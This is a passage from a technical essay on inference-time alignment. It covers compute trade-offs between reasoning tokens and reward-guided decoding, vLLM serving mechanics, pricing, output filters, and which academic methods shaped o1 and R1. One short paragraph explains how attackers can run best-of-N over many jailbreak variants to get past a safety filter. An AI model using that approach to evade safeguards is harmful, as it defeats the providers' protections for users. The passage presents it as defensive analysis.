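*Reasoning over Boundaries* comes closest, testing critique and revision, TPO and a method called MoreThink on the same 1,500 prompts, using both reasoning and ordinary models. An unsafe answer scores zero, while a safe one scores between 0.3 and 1 depending on how many of the other instructions it follows. The paper's own method, ALIGN3, raised Qwen3-14B's score from 51.0% to 62.9%. But ALIGN3 is itself a way of directing the model's reasoning, and the methods did not all have the same compute budget.

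The experiment would be affordable. By the usual estimate, the 60 TFLOP that Saffron-1 needed would pay for about 3,750 tokens of reasoning from an 8-billion-parameter model. A fair test would start with a single reasoning model that has learned safety rules, and divide the same budget in different ways. Suppose the model has 8 billion parameters, the safety scorer has 1 billion, and each request gets 288 TFLOP. Ignoring the extra attention compute for long texts, that budget would buy any of these:

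- one answer with 18,000 tokens, including its reasoning, and no scorer
- two answers with 8,000 tokens each, from which the scorer picks one
- eight answers with 2,000 tokens each, from which the scorer picks one
- a guided search such as Saffron-1, stopped when it reaches the same total

Researchers would repeat this test at several compute budgets, with random selection as a control. They would use a judge unrelated to the scorer, have people check a sample of its judgments, and include harmless requests so that a system could not get the best score by refusing everything. Attackers would need time to adapt to each defence separately. Researchers would also count the compute used to train the scorer, divided by the expected number of requests.

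If the single long answer were as safe as the best of eight, that would strongly support the performance claim. But there are reasons to expect it to be less safe, at least for small open models. Wu and colleagues found that longer reasoning barely changed how often such models refused plainly harmful requests, while the April 2026 study found safe answers among repeated samples. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) also cites evidence that longer reasoning can reinforce a mistake and even make a model less safe. A fresh sample gives the model a chance to avoid that mistake. The result is harder to predict for frontier models, because o1-preview resisted human attackers better when it reasoned for longer.

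## Deployed systems: why reasoning tokens were adopted and stepwise reward models were not

Two methods that use the same number of operations can differ greatly in how easy they are to deploy. Companies serve many users at once from the same hardware, using software built around a single model that generates one token at a time. That software can produce a long chain of thought without changes, but it would need changes to run a reward model that scores every token, even if the hardware could handle it.

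### How a serving engine works

A serving engine is the software that takes in requests and runs a model on them. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how the open-source engine vLLM does this. The engine chooses which requests to work on, runs the model once on the chosen requests, and adds a new token to each answer. It repeats these steps until the answers are complete.

Handling many requests together saves time because the GPU must read all the model's weights from memory to produce even one token. Suppose a model has 8 billion parameters stored at 2 bytes each, and each second the GPU can read 2 terabytes and perform 300 trillion operations. Reading the weights takes 8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds. The GPU could process about 150 tokens, each for a different request, in the time it takes to read the weights once.

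Continuous batching keeps the GPU supplied with work by updating the batch after every step. The engine removes each completed answer at once and adds a waiting request in its place. In a simpler system, a new request would wait until every answer in the current batch was complete.

For every token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, which later tokens use. The engine stores these lists in a key-value cache, so at each step it has to process only the newest token instead of the whole text. vLLM stores them in blocks of 16 tokens, and requests that begin with the same text can share complete blocks. The cache can become large. For a model built like Llama 3.1 8B, Gordic's formula gives about 131 kilobytes per token, or 0.7 gigabytes for 5,500 tokens.

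Speculative decoding uses computing capacity that the GPU would otherwise leave idle. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, say four, and the large model checks all of them in one pass. The engine goes through the guesses in order and accepts each one that the large model gives at least as much probability as the draft model did. If the large model gives a guess less probability, the engine accepts it with probability equal to the ratio of the two, so a token that the draft model gave 50% and the large model gives 40% is accepted 80% of the time. At the first rejection, the engine samples a replacement from an adjusted distribution and discards the remaining guesses. One pass of the large model can yield up to five tokens. The output follows the same distribution as it would without the draft model, so speculative decoding makes a model faster without changing its alignment.

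Reasoning tokens benefit from all three techniques because they are ordinary tokens from the same model. The engine doesn't have to handle chain-of-thought tokens differently from answer tokens.

### 5,000 scores or 5,000 tokens

Suppose a model must write a 500-token answer. A reward-guided decoder like ARGS might score 10 candidates for each token, which takes 5,000 reward evaluations. A reasoning model might instead write 5,000 extra tokens before giving its answer. If both the language model and the reward model have 8 billion parameters, the extra reasoning takes about 80 TFLOP. The compute for the reward evaluations depends on how much text the reward model processes each time.

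| How the reward model scores candidates | Tokens it processes | TFLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Processes the whole answer so far for every candidate | 1.25 million | 20,000 |
| Reuses complete 16-token cache blocks | 42,000 | 680 |
| Processes only the candidate token | 5,000 | 80 |
| Scores the whole vocabulary in one pass | 500 | 8 |

These figures leave out the prompt and the extra attention compute for long texts. An operator running the reward model in an ordinary engine would get roughly the figures in the second row, because vLLM cannot reuse an incomplete block. Achieving those in the third row requires purpose-built code. The last row describes an autoregressive reward model such as GenARM's, where the number of candidates does not affect the figures.

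Even in the third row, where the operations match, the two methods differ in how many passes they must run in sequence. The reasoning model writes 5,500 tokens one after another, which takes 44 seconds at 8 milliseconds each. The guided decoder alternates between the two models for 500 steps, so it needs 1,000 passes and could finish in 8 seconds. Speculative decoding would narrow the gap, but the user would probably still wait longer for the reasoning model.

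The guided decoder instead needs memory for the reward model, whose weights take up 16 gigabytes, enough to cache 22 reasoning requests of 5,500 tokens. The language model also has to wait for scores before it can continue. Of the 5,000 scores, 4,500 are for tokens the decoder discards, whereas every reasoning token stays in the context and can affect the answer.

With 50 guided requests running at once, the reward model receives 500 tokens per step, more than the 150 it can process in the time it takes to read its weights. Its pass takes about 27 milliseconds, and the language model's takes 8. With 50 reasoning requests, the model processes 50 tokens per step, but reading the requests' caches adds about 9 milliseconds on average. By these estimates, the 50 reasoning answers would take 94 seconds on one GPU, and the 50 guided answers would take about 18 seconds on two.

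The hardware therefore doesn't rule out stepwise reward models, and an efficient one could take less GPU time than long reasoning. But these estimates assume no delay in moving work between the two models. vLLM already uses the CPU to manage requests between forward passes, and faster GPUs make that work a larger share of each step. A second model adds another handover for every token.

Scoring candidate tokens with a reward model also makes speculative decoding harder to use. If the draft model proposes four tokens, the reward model has to score ten candidates at each of four positions, and the engine discards the scores for every position after the first rejected token. Developers have to write and maintain code for this, whereas reasoning models could run on existing engines. Reasoning models also improved greatly with extra compute in mathematics and programming, where developers most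 wanted gains. In the preference experiments described earlier, the better of the guided decoders did about as well as DPO.

### How much faster guided decoding has become

Scoring whole segments instead of single tokens reduces the number of handovers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, describe the method CARDS, which works as follows:

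1. The language model writes until it becomes uncertain about the next token, which tends to happen at the start of a new phrase or idea.
2. An ordinary reward model scores the answer so far.
3. If the score reaches a threshold, CARDS keeps the new segment. If the score falls short, CARDS keeps the segment with a probability of exp((score − threshold)/β).
4. If CARDS rejects the segment, the language model writes another.

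The threshold rises as the answer gets longer. Li and colleagues set β to 0.7, so a segment that scores one point below the threshold survives 24% of the time. They argue that an ordinary reward model can judge a complete phrase fairly accurately, which avoids part of ARGS's problem with partial texts.

The table shows what each method needed for answers of 128 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

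| Method | Language-model passes per answer | Reward-model passes per answer | Minutes for 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 234.7 |
| ARGS, 40 candidates per token | 128 | 5,120 | 238.7 |
| TreeBoN | 856 | 45 | 96.2 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 75.8 |

CARDS, which scores text in segments, took 68% less time than best-of-20 or ARGS. TreeBoN also scores segments and was nearly as fast, so most of the saving probably comes from segment scoring rather than the details of CARDS. Even CARDS generated about 6.5 tokens for every one it kept.

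The time CARDS saves over best-of-20 may disappear in a real service. Each best-of-20 answer took about 141 seconds, or 55 milliseconds per pass, so the 20 candidates appear to have run one after another. A serving engine would generate them in parallel, which at the same speed per pass would take about 7 seconds plus scoring time, compared with 45 seconds for CARDS.

CARDS is harder to run in parallel because requests in the same batch reject segments at different times. Li and colleagues tried ending every request's segment at the same point, based on the average uncertainty across the batch. On a Mistral model, processing four requests together instead of one lowered the average reward from 12.17 to 9.74 and raised the number of language-model passes from 568 to 927. GPT-4's rating of the answers fell only slightly, from 7.66 to 7.48 out of 10. Li and colleagues suggest that continuous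 batching could solve the timing problem but leave this to future work.

Another approach lets a small model write most of the text. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, combine soft best-of-N with a draft model. The draft model writes several versions of the next reasoning step, and the method gives each version y the adjusted reward

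r̃(y) = r(y) + β log(p_large(y)/p_small(y))

It then picks a version with probability proportional to exp(r̃(y)/β). The second term corrects for the small model having written the text, so the choice approaches the large model's KL-regularised target as the number of versions grows. If the chosen version's adjusted reward is below 0.5, the large model writes a new set of versions to choose from. The large model can check a finished step in one pass, which is much faster than writing it.

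This method reduced the total time per answer by up to 28% compared with soft best-of-N from the large model. The 28% reduction came from the Qwen3 models, with a 1.7-billion-parameter draft model, a 14-billion-parameter target and four versions of each step. With 16 versions, accuracy was about 3% lower in relative terms. Each model ran on its own GPU, so the method used three GPUs instead of two. Even with the 28% reduction, it therefore used 8% more GPU time overall. Geuter and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter process reward model took a significant share of the time, and that a smaller one would probably save more time.

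Both papers measure how much faster their guided decoding methods are than other guided decoding methods. Neither compares its method with a reasoning model, and Geuter and colleagues turned off Qwen3's thinking mode.

A small enough scorer adds little delay when an engine processes requests in batches. *DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-layer network to estimate how well an answer will turn out, and adjusts the language model's internal state to improve that estimate. On 1,000 prompts run one at a time on Qwen-7B, DNAlign took 124 minutes and the unmodified model took 51. In batches of ten, the times were 12.4 and 10.6 minutes, so the extra time fell from 142% to 18%. These timings suggest that the scorer's size matters more for speed than whether it runs at every token. DNAlign's measured gains in reward are less convincing, because the same reward model trained the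 network and scored the results.

### What vLLM removed and what it kept

vLLM's developers rewrote the engine in 2025 and dropped several features. An early guide to the new version listed two of them, `best_of` and per-request logits processors, as not planned "unless there is strong demand". Both are now gone. vLLM gives "limited usage" as the reason for removing `best_of`.

vLLM's `best_of` parameter ranked answers by the probability the language model gave them. In *Deprecation of the best_of Sampling Parameter in vLLM V1*, WoosukKwon wrote that very few people used it, that users had found probability an unreliable guide to quality, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer offered the option in their current services. This is weak evidence about demand for reward models, because `best_of` did not use one and anyone who wants best-of-N can still ask vLLM for several answers and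 score them with a separate program.

The removal of per-request logits processors is more relevant, because attaching a processor to a single request would have been a natural way to add a method like ARGS. A logits processor changes logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens, before sampling.

vLLM did replace this feature. According to vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors*, the operator can install custom processors when the engine starts but cannot add more while it is running. A request can turn on an installed processor and send it settings. An operator could therefore still offer reward-guided decoding and let each user choose the weight on the reward, but a user can no longer bring a new method along with a request.

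Speed seems to be the reason deployed systems did not adopt stepwise reward models. According to vLLM's *Logits Processors*, a processor receives one table of scores for every request in the batch and must track requests as they join, leave or change position. This works well for quick arithmetic on the whole table, but if a processor had to wait for a reward model to score one user's candidates, every other request in the batch would wait too. There is still some demand for custom processors, since NVIDIA's *Logits Processing* describes an adapter that connects them to vLLM.

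vLLM kept structured output, which forces a model to follow a format. In Gordic's example, a user wants a model to label sentences as "Positive" or "Negative". If each token is one letter, the engine allows only "P" or "N" at first. After "P" it allows only "o", and so on. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, so the model can't choose it.

Structured output makes a model's text follow a stated rule without changing the model's weights, so it counts as inference-time alignment, although only for format. It guides the model at every token, using a rule instead of a reward model, and a program can apply that rule quickly and exactly. This is useful to developers because software that reads a model's output may fail if a single bracket is missing. However, the rule can't be used to check whether "Positive" is the right label, and no comparable rule could determine whether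 advice on a cover letter is good.

These changes show that users of one open-source engine made little use of likelihood-based selection, but they don't show that reasoning models replaced it. WoosukKwon's proposal doesn't mention reasoning models.

### Prices, settings and closed models

Reasoning tokens also fit the way companies already charged for their models. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, although customers cannot see them. *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a post on OpenAI's forum, gives an example in which a model uses 3,000 reasoning tokens and returns a 300-token answer, and the customer pays for about 3,300 tokens. IntuitionLabs reports that Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek also charge for reasoning at the output rate.

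A provider could charge for reward evaluations too, but it would need to explain the charges to customers. The number of evaluations depends on how many candidates there are and how often the decoder rejects them, and the price of each evaluation depends on the size of a reward model the customer didn't choose. The provider could include these charges in the price per token, but an answer that needed many rejections would then reduce its profit.

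Settings are also simpler. OpenAI's customers choose a level of reasoning effort, from "none" or "minimal" up to "max", although each model supports only some of the levels. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI now recommends for most reasoning work, doesn't support "none". This supports the use claim, because customers can't turn off reasoning on that model.

CARDS, by comparison, has four main settings, including an uncertainty threshold and a reward goal. Li and colleagues set the threshold to 3.0 for Llama and 2.0 for Mistral, and warn that reproducing their results depends on choosing it well. A company could hide these settings behind one control, but it would have to retune them whenever it changed the language model or the reward model.

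Customers can't easily add a stepwise reward model to a closed model. OpenAI doesn't return the reasoning text, so a customer's process reward model has nothing to score until the answer appears. Best-of-N on finished answers still works, but the customer pays for the hidden reasoning behind every candidate. In the forum example, best-of-8 would use about 26,400 billed tokens to deliver a 300-token answer. Closed access explains why customers don't use guided decoding, but not why providers don't, since they have access to everything it requires.

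A provider has more reason to worry about overoptimisation. CARDS's results on Mistral show that a reward model's score can rise sharply while another judge's rating barely changes. The average reward rose from 5.05 for the unguided model to 12.49 with CARDS, while GPT-4's rating rose only from 7.05 to 7.65. TreeBoN reached a reward of 9.46 and a rating of 7.58, so CARDS's reward was about three points higher but its rating was only 0.07 higher. Quality didn't fall here, but a provider would have to check that it also held up on the much wider range of requests its customers send.

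Training on a reward model carries the same risk, but the developer can test the finished model before release and choose an earlier version if the finished one looks worse. With guided decoding, the reward model still selects text for every request after release, including requests unlike any in its training data.

It is hard to say which of these reasons mattered most. DeepSeek has explained why it gave up process reward models, but its explanation is mainly about using them for training. My estimates suggest that the hardware load alone wouldn't have ruled out an efficient token-level scorer. The extra engineering and the smaller gains in quality seem to have mattered more, with pricing and settings making the choice easier.

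### What products still run around the model

Some commercial products still use outer procedures with reasoning models. OpenAI offers a "pro" mode for difficult tasks on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models. It does more model work than the standard mode to produce one final answer, and the customer pays for all of those tokens at the usual rate. This description would fit writing several answers in parallel and selecting or combining them, and Lambert reports that expensive "Pro" tiers often use relatives of best-of-N. It would also fit other procedures, so it doesn't establish which one OpenAI uses.

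Customers set pro mode separately from reasoning effort, so OpenAI sells two ways to use more compute on a question and evidently expects some customers to want both. It would have little reason to offer a slower and more expensive mode if raising the reasoning effort worked just as well. If pro mode does use parallel answers, then, its existence counts against the performance claim, as o1's gain from reranking 1,000 answers did.

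Whether such a mode is inference-time alignment depends on how it selects answers. If it selects the answer most likely to be correct, it uses test-time compute to improve accuracy. If it uses a reward model trained on human preferences, or checks answers against written rules, it also does alignment. The same model could do both by choosing the answer most likely to be correct among those that follow the rules.

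Safety filters more clearly qualify as inference-time alignment, though in a simple form. OpenAI's guide has instructions for handling responses interrupted by its content filter, separate from those for responses that ran out of tokens. The filter enforces rules by changing what the user receives after generation has begun, without changing the model's weights. It resembles rejection sampling, except that it doesn't draw another response after interrupting one.

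A classifier that screens the user's request before it reaches the model is a borderline case. It can prevent harmful answers by blocking requests, but it does not change how the model answers the requests it lets through. Under the definition used here, it is a safety measure but not inference-time alignment.

Output filters avoid several difficulties of stepwise reward models. A filter can check an answer while the language model is still writing it and intervene only if it finds a problem, so the model doesn't have to wait for a score at every token. It also requires no alternative candidates and, unlike best-of-N, doesn't favour the answers with the most inflated scores, because it only checks whether an answer is acceptable.

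A filter can still make mistakes, and attackers can search for requests that exploit them. If one jailbreak attempt in 100 gets past the filter, someone who can try 1,000 versions will probably find several that work. The attacker is then running best-of-N against the filter, and the provider has to limit the number of attempts or retrain the filter on the attacks that succeeded.

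## The written record: which academic ideas reached reasoning models

A method can shape a reasoning model without running in the finished product. For example, a developer can use best-of-N to produce training data. One reading of the history is that the inference-time work of 2020 to 2024 was a precursor of reasoning models in this sense, and the other is that it was a dead end and developers succeeded by using other methods.

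Published papers give the strongest evidence that an academic method reached a reasoning model when the model's developers name it as part of their training. Shared authors between the method's paper and the model's paper show that the developers knew the method well, but not that they used it. A citation is weaker evidence, because researchers also cite work they reject. Resemblance is the weakest, because two groups can arrive at checking and backtracking independently.

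### Verifiers and process rewards

In their late-2024 lecture *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, Rush and Ritter outline the main steps in this line of work. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI sampled many solutions to each maths word problem and had a trained verifier choose one. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) and Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) then studied verifiers that score each step. Lightman's team paid people to label the steps.

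Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, replaced the human labellers with sampling. A model finishes a partial solution N times, and a program checks the answers:

step score = correct completions / N

A reasoning step can be scored by the fraction of completions from it that reach the right answer, so a step scores 0.75 if six of eight do. A process reward model then learns to predict these scores. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), early work mainly used such models to rerank finished solutions, but Math-Shepherd also used the verifier's scores for training, as rewards for PPO.

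Some of the researchers behind this line of work also worked on o1. Seven of the 2021 paper's twelve authors, and five of the ten on Lightman's paper, appear in OpenAI's list of o1 contributors. Cobbe and Lightman are among the 21 "foundational contributors", and Jerry Tworek, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, led the research overall. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* describes Lightman's early team, MathGen, as instrumental to the company's reasoning models. At o1's launch, OpenAI also reranked 1,000 answers with a learned scorer, much as Cobbe and colleagues had reranked solutions three years earlier.

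DeepSeek had the same kind of expertise but reached a different conclusion. Peiyi Wang, Runxin Xu and Yu Wu helped develop process rewards in *Math-Shepherd*. They also co-wrote *DeepSeek-R1*, which cites the earlier work on process rewards and explains why DeepSeek abandoned them. Zhihong Shao, who also co-wrote *Math-Shepherd*, later led *DeepSeekMath-V2*, which returned to a learned verifier for proofs that no rule could check.

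### Best-of-N as a source of training data

Best-of-N's route into training is the easiest to document. Rush and Ritter call the simplest version "guess and check," which means sampling several chains of thought, keeping those that reach a correct answer and training on them. They trace it partly to Cobbe and colleagues' verifier paper and to WebGPT. At least four of WebGPT's authors later worked on o1. DeepSeek used the same idea for R1. It sampled answers from a partly trained model, kept the good ones and included them in a set of about 800,000 fine-tuning examples.

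Best-of-N distillation trains a model so that its single answers follow the same distribution as the answers best-of-N selects. *BOND* (2024) introduced the method, and *Faster WIND* (2024) gives the reason for it, which is that drawing N answers for every query takes a lot of compute. In the cover-letter example, a model distilled from best-of-4 would give answer C on its first attempt 34% of the time, up from 10%.

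*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round can only match best-of-N from the starting model. BOND therefore repeats the process on the distilled model. Choosing the best of four answers that are each the best of four is the same as choosing the best of 16, so a second perfect round would raise C to 81%. Eight rounds would match best-of-65,536, which is roughly what a divergence of 10 nats requires. Distillation makes such large shifts practical, but it also makes a flawed reward model easier to overoptimise.

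Google DeepMind developed BOND and reused it in a released model, Gemma 3. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says the model's reinforcement learning used improved versions of BOND and two other methods. This is the clearest reuse of a named component in any of the four lines. The largest Gemma 3 model scored 1338 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, compared with 1363 for R1 and 1352 for o1. These scores don't show how much BOND contributed, because Gemma 3 also learned from a larger teacher model. The report also classes Gemma 3 with "non-thinking" models, so it is evidence that best-of-N reached a modern product, but not that it reached a reasoning model.

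### Self-critique and written rules

In its account of deliberative alignment, OpenAI cites Constitutional AI and Self-Refine as methods it departs from. The citations show only that its researchers knew of the earlier work.

Deliberative alignment's training has more in common with Constitutional AI than that contrast suggests. In the second phase of Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues sampled pairs of answers, had a model judge which was better, and trained a preference model on those judgments to supply the reward. Deliberative alignment also takes its reward from a model that judges answers by written rules. Bai and colleagues used chain-of-thought reasoning in both phases of training, so Astral Codex Ten's description of deliberative alignment as constitutional AI plus chain of thought is slightly misleading.

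R1-Zero's self-correction seems to have a different origin. DeepSeek counted ten words associated with reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "retry", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek had not prompted the model to criticise a draft or fine-tuned it on examples of such criticism. R1-Zero's self-correction therefore only resembles Self-Refine, though the pretraining text surely contained people correcting themselves.

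Prompted critique also continues as a separate method. In *Reflect* (January 2026), a model answers with a set of principles in its prompt, evaluates the answer against them, and then criticises and revises it. *Reflect* reports better adherence to the principles, even for GPT-4 and Claude 3, and proposes training later models on the revised answers, as Anthropic did with Constitutional AI.

### Token-level reward guidance

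Methods such as ARGS and GenARM have had the least visible influence on developers' work. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI don't describe using them in the reports discussed earlier, and the Gemma Team doesn't list them among its post-training techniques. Lack of awareness probably doesn't explain the omission at Google DeepMind, because most of the controlled decoding team worked there.

Researchers have nevertheless kept publishing these methods, including GGRO, ALIGNBEAM and DNAlign in 2026. This work may continue because some users still can't retrain their models, so the new papers aren't evidence that developers are about to adopt the methods. The methods may still work for those users even though developers haven't adopted them.

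### The late-2024 guesses about o1

OpenAI released o1 without explaining how it had trained the model, and many outsiders guessed that it ran an explicit search. OpenAI's staff included Noam Brown, known for programs that used search to win at poker. The introduction to Sequoia Capital's interview with three of o1's developers, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, described o1 as a merging of language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning. The comparison encouraged the guess because AlphaGo had relied on tree search.

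Lambert first proposed that OpenAI had trained o1 with process rewards, and that o1 searched one step ahead when answering, with a verifier scoring each possible step. Rush and Ritter considered four "suspects":

| Suspect | How it would work | Their main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Train on sampled solutions that turn out correct | No evidence that it teaches planning or correction |
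| Process rewards | Score steps to guide the sampling, then train on the successes | May not be enough for planning |
| Search, as in AlphaZero | Train on the results of a guided tree search | Complex, and expensive to keep many branches open |
| Learning to correct | Train on failed attempts followed by successful corrections | Complex training and little evidence |

They were open about how little they had to go on, listing "rumors from social media" among their sources.

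Other researchers tried to rebuild o1 from such guesses. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, began on the day o1 was released. They built trees of reasoning steps, evaluated the steps with a process reward model, and turned the trees into long texts that included mistakes and corrections. Fine-tuning on 327 of these texts raised accuracy on MATH-500 by about 8 points more than fine-tuning on direct solutions. They believed this method was the most crucial part of o1 they had decoded. In December, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling of Search and Learning*, proposed a broader roadmap with search as one of four components. They wanted to use search to generate better training data and to improve answers at test time, but warned that more search could make answers worse if it produced solutions unlike those the reward model was trained on.

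Lambert had changed his mind earlier that month, arguing in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) that o1 could be a single model, trained by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, that writes one long chain of thought. The main evidence for search had been OpenAI's chart of accuracy rising with test-time compute, which seemed to require a program to control how much the model searched. Lambert pointed out that OpenAI could have made the chart without such a program, by sampling many answers to each question, grouping them by length and plotting each group's accuracy. He had also seen a model write phrases like "wait, let me check that" after his own team trained it for unusually long on checkable answers.

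His revised account still included some outside help. He supposed that when o1 failed during training, another model found the error in its reasoning and supplied a better next step, which he admitted was close in spirit to a process reward. R1-Zero later learned to reason without this help. After R1's release, Hoogland concluded in *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* that guess and check might have been enough, without process reward models or tree search. R1's success proved that a reasoning model didn't need them, but not that o1 had done without them.

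### How far the guesses led researchers astray

Work on step scores and search continued long after R1. Zheng and colleagues list ten reward models that score reasoning steps directly, eight of them from 2025. *DeepSearch* (2025) moved Monte Carlo tree search into reinforcement learning, starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. It selects promising positions from anywhere in the tree instead of always starting at the root. When a search finds no correct answer, it trains on the model's most confident mistake, which raised the average score by 0.86 points compared with choosing a mistake at random. This is a sensible answer to some of DeepSeek's difficulties with search, but results from such a small model can't show whether it would have helped R1.

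The guesses about o1 don't explain all of this work, since research on process rewards was already under way in 2022 and the survey also covers web browsing, medicine and robotics, where final answers can be hard to check. The guesses were still partly right. Qin and colleagues trained a model to write out a search, including failed attempts, as one continuous text, and Moonshot AI described Kimi k1.5's reasoning in similar terms a few months later. If R1 is a fair guide, Qin and colleagues were wrong to think they needed a tree and a step scorer to produce such text.

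Scale may explain why university groups didn't find the simpler route first. R1-Zero's training took 512 GPUs about 198 hours, which would cost $202,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price, and it started from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. A group that stopped a similar run at step 4,000 would have seen the model hardly ever use the word "wait". In Interconnects' *Interviewing Ross Taylor*, the AI researcher argues that most open research on reasoning since R1 has been unhelpful because the researchers lacked the compute to see what matters. He thinks the best of it made simple changes to GRPO.

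### Training a model for the selection it will meet

Some recent work trains models to work well with selection, whereas distillation aims for a model that needs none. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) trains a model to produce good candidates for best-of-N. The model can give riskier answers, because one excellent answer among several poor ones is enough.

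Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, apply this idea to several selection procedures. If a model answers correctly with probability p, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The benefit of a small increase in p is the derivative

dP/dp = N(1 − p)^(N−1)

With 16 attempts, this derivative is 7.4 when p is 5% but only 0.0005 when p is 50%, because a model that is right half the time will almost certainly succeed at least once. In reinforcement learning, Ousherovitch and Tewari multiply each training update by it. In fine-tuning, they multiply by (p/P) × dP/dp instead, because fine-tuning works on the logarithm of the probability. With either weight, the model learns mostly from problems it rarely solves. For majority voting, they use a weight that is largest when the vote is close.

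They tested the method on competition maths with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Fine-tuning the model to solve each problem at least once in 64 attempts raised the share it solved that way from 59.8% to 67.6%, but lowered single-answer accuracy from 15.8% to 13.5%. Reinforcement learning for a majority vote among four answers raised the accuracy of a 16-answer vote from 19.2% to 23.0%. That gain is uncertain, since each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points. They tested best-of-N only on a model that generates proteins.

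Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, address a practical obstacle. Training directly for best-of-128 would normally require at least 128 sampled answers per prompt. They sample fewer and estimate the best score from the top quarter:

expected best score ≈ μ + cσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the top quarter, and c grows with N. The formula assumes that high rewards follow the tail of a normal distribution. The table shows reward scores for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 64 answers per prompt.

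| Training method | One answer | Best of 64 | Best of 128 | Best of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without rescaled rewards | −1.13 | 11.03 | 12.15 | 13.27 |
| GRPO with rescaled rewards | 0.45 | 12.00 | 13.12 | 14.21 |
| Tail method | 0.58 | 12.57 | 13.72 | 14.75 |

The model trained by the tail method scored higher with 128 answers than the first GRPO model with 256. DeepSeek-v4 Pro, a language model not used in the training, preferred the tail-trained model's selected answers 60.8% of the time.

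However, about three fifths of the gain at 128 answers came from rescaling the rewards within each group of answers, which has nothing to do with best-of-N. The judge preferred the tail method to rescaled GRPO only 54.4% of the time on 250 prompts, which could be chance. The tail method also improved single answers, and raising its target from 128 to 512 made best-of-512 worse. It may therefore work partly by improving training in general, and depend less on the deployed selection rule than its derivation suggests.

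These studies are evidence that researchers are merging the two traditions. Neither tested a large reasoning model, and no developer has announced using their methods in one.

### The best case for each reading

R1-Zero needed a strong base model, a chain of thought, questions with checkable answers and an algorithm that rewarded the better attempts. Inference-time research contributed to most of these. Jason Wei, first author of the 2022 paper that made chain-of-thought prompting popular, was a foundational contributor to o1. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, 16 in one of DeepSeek's runs, and favours those that score above the group's average. This resembles best-of-N, which also samples and scores answers, except that GRPO uses the scores to update the model's weights. On the precursor reading, developers moved a familiar procedure into training and no longer needed a separate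 program to run it at inference.

The case that academic inference-time alignment was a dead end starts with R1-Zero, whose recipe would be the same if nobody had invented Tree of Thoughts, Self-Refine, process reward models or ARGS. Chain-of-thought prompting and automatic checking were general tools of language-model research, so inference-time alignment deserves little credit for them. DeepSeek had also tried two of the more elaborate methods and employed some of the inventors of one of them.

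For R1-Zero, the second argument is more convincing. It is weaker for finished products, which also had to reflect human preferences and follow safety rules. To meet those requirements, developers drew on reward models, AI feedback and selection. But much of the work with the clearest influence came from company laboratories and concerned mathematics. Token-level guidance, which university researchers developed largely to steer models towards human preferences, has the least visible influence.

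### What developers have not published

OpenAI has never published o1's full training recipe, and its list of contributors doesn't describe methods. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI used process rewards at some stage, or how it trained the scorer that chose among 1,000 answers. Developers could also use guided decoding privately to write training examples, and this would leave no sign in the finished model.

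DeepSeek published more, but its account of R1's development also has gaps. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that DeepSeek places its failed attempts only in the "early stages" of that development, without saying whether they came before or after R1-Zero. If they came first, the failure of search may have pushed DeepSeek towards the simpler method. If R1-Zero already worked, DeepSeek had less reason to spend months getting search to work, and its decision to stop is weaker evidence that search could not have succeeded.
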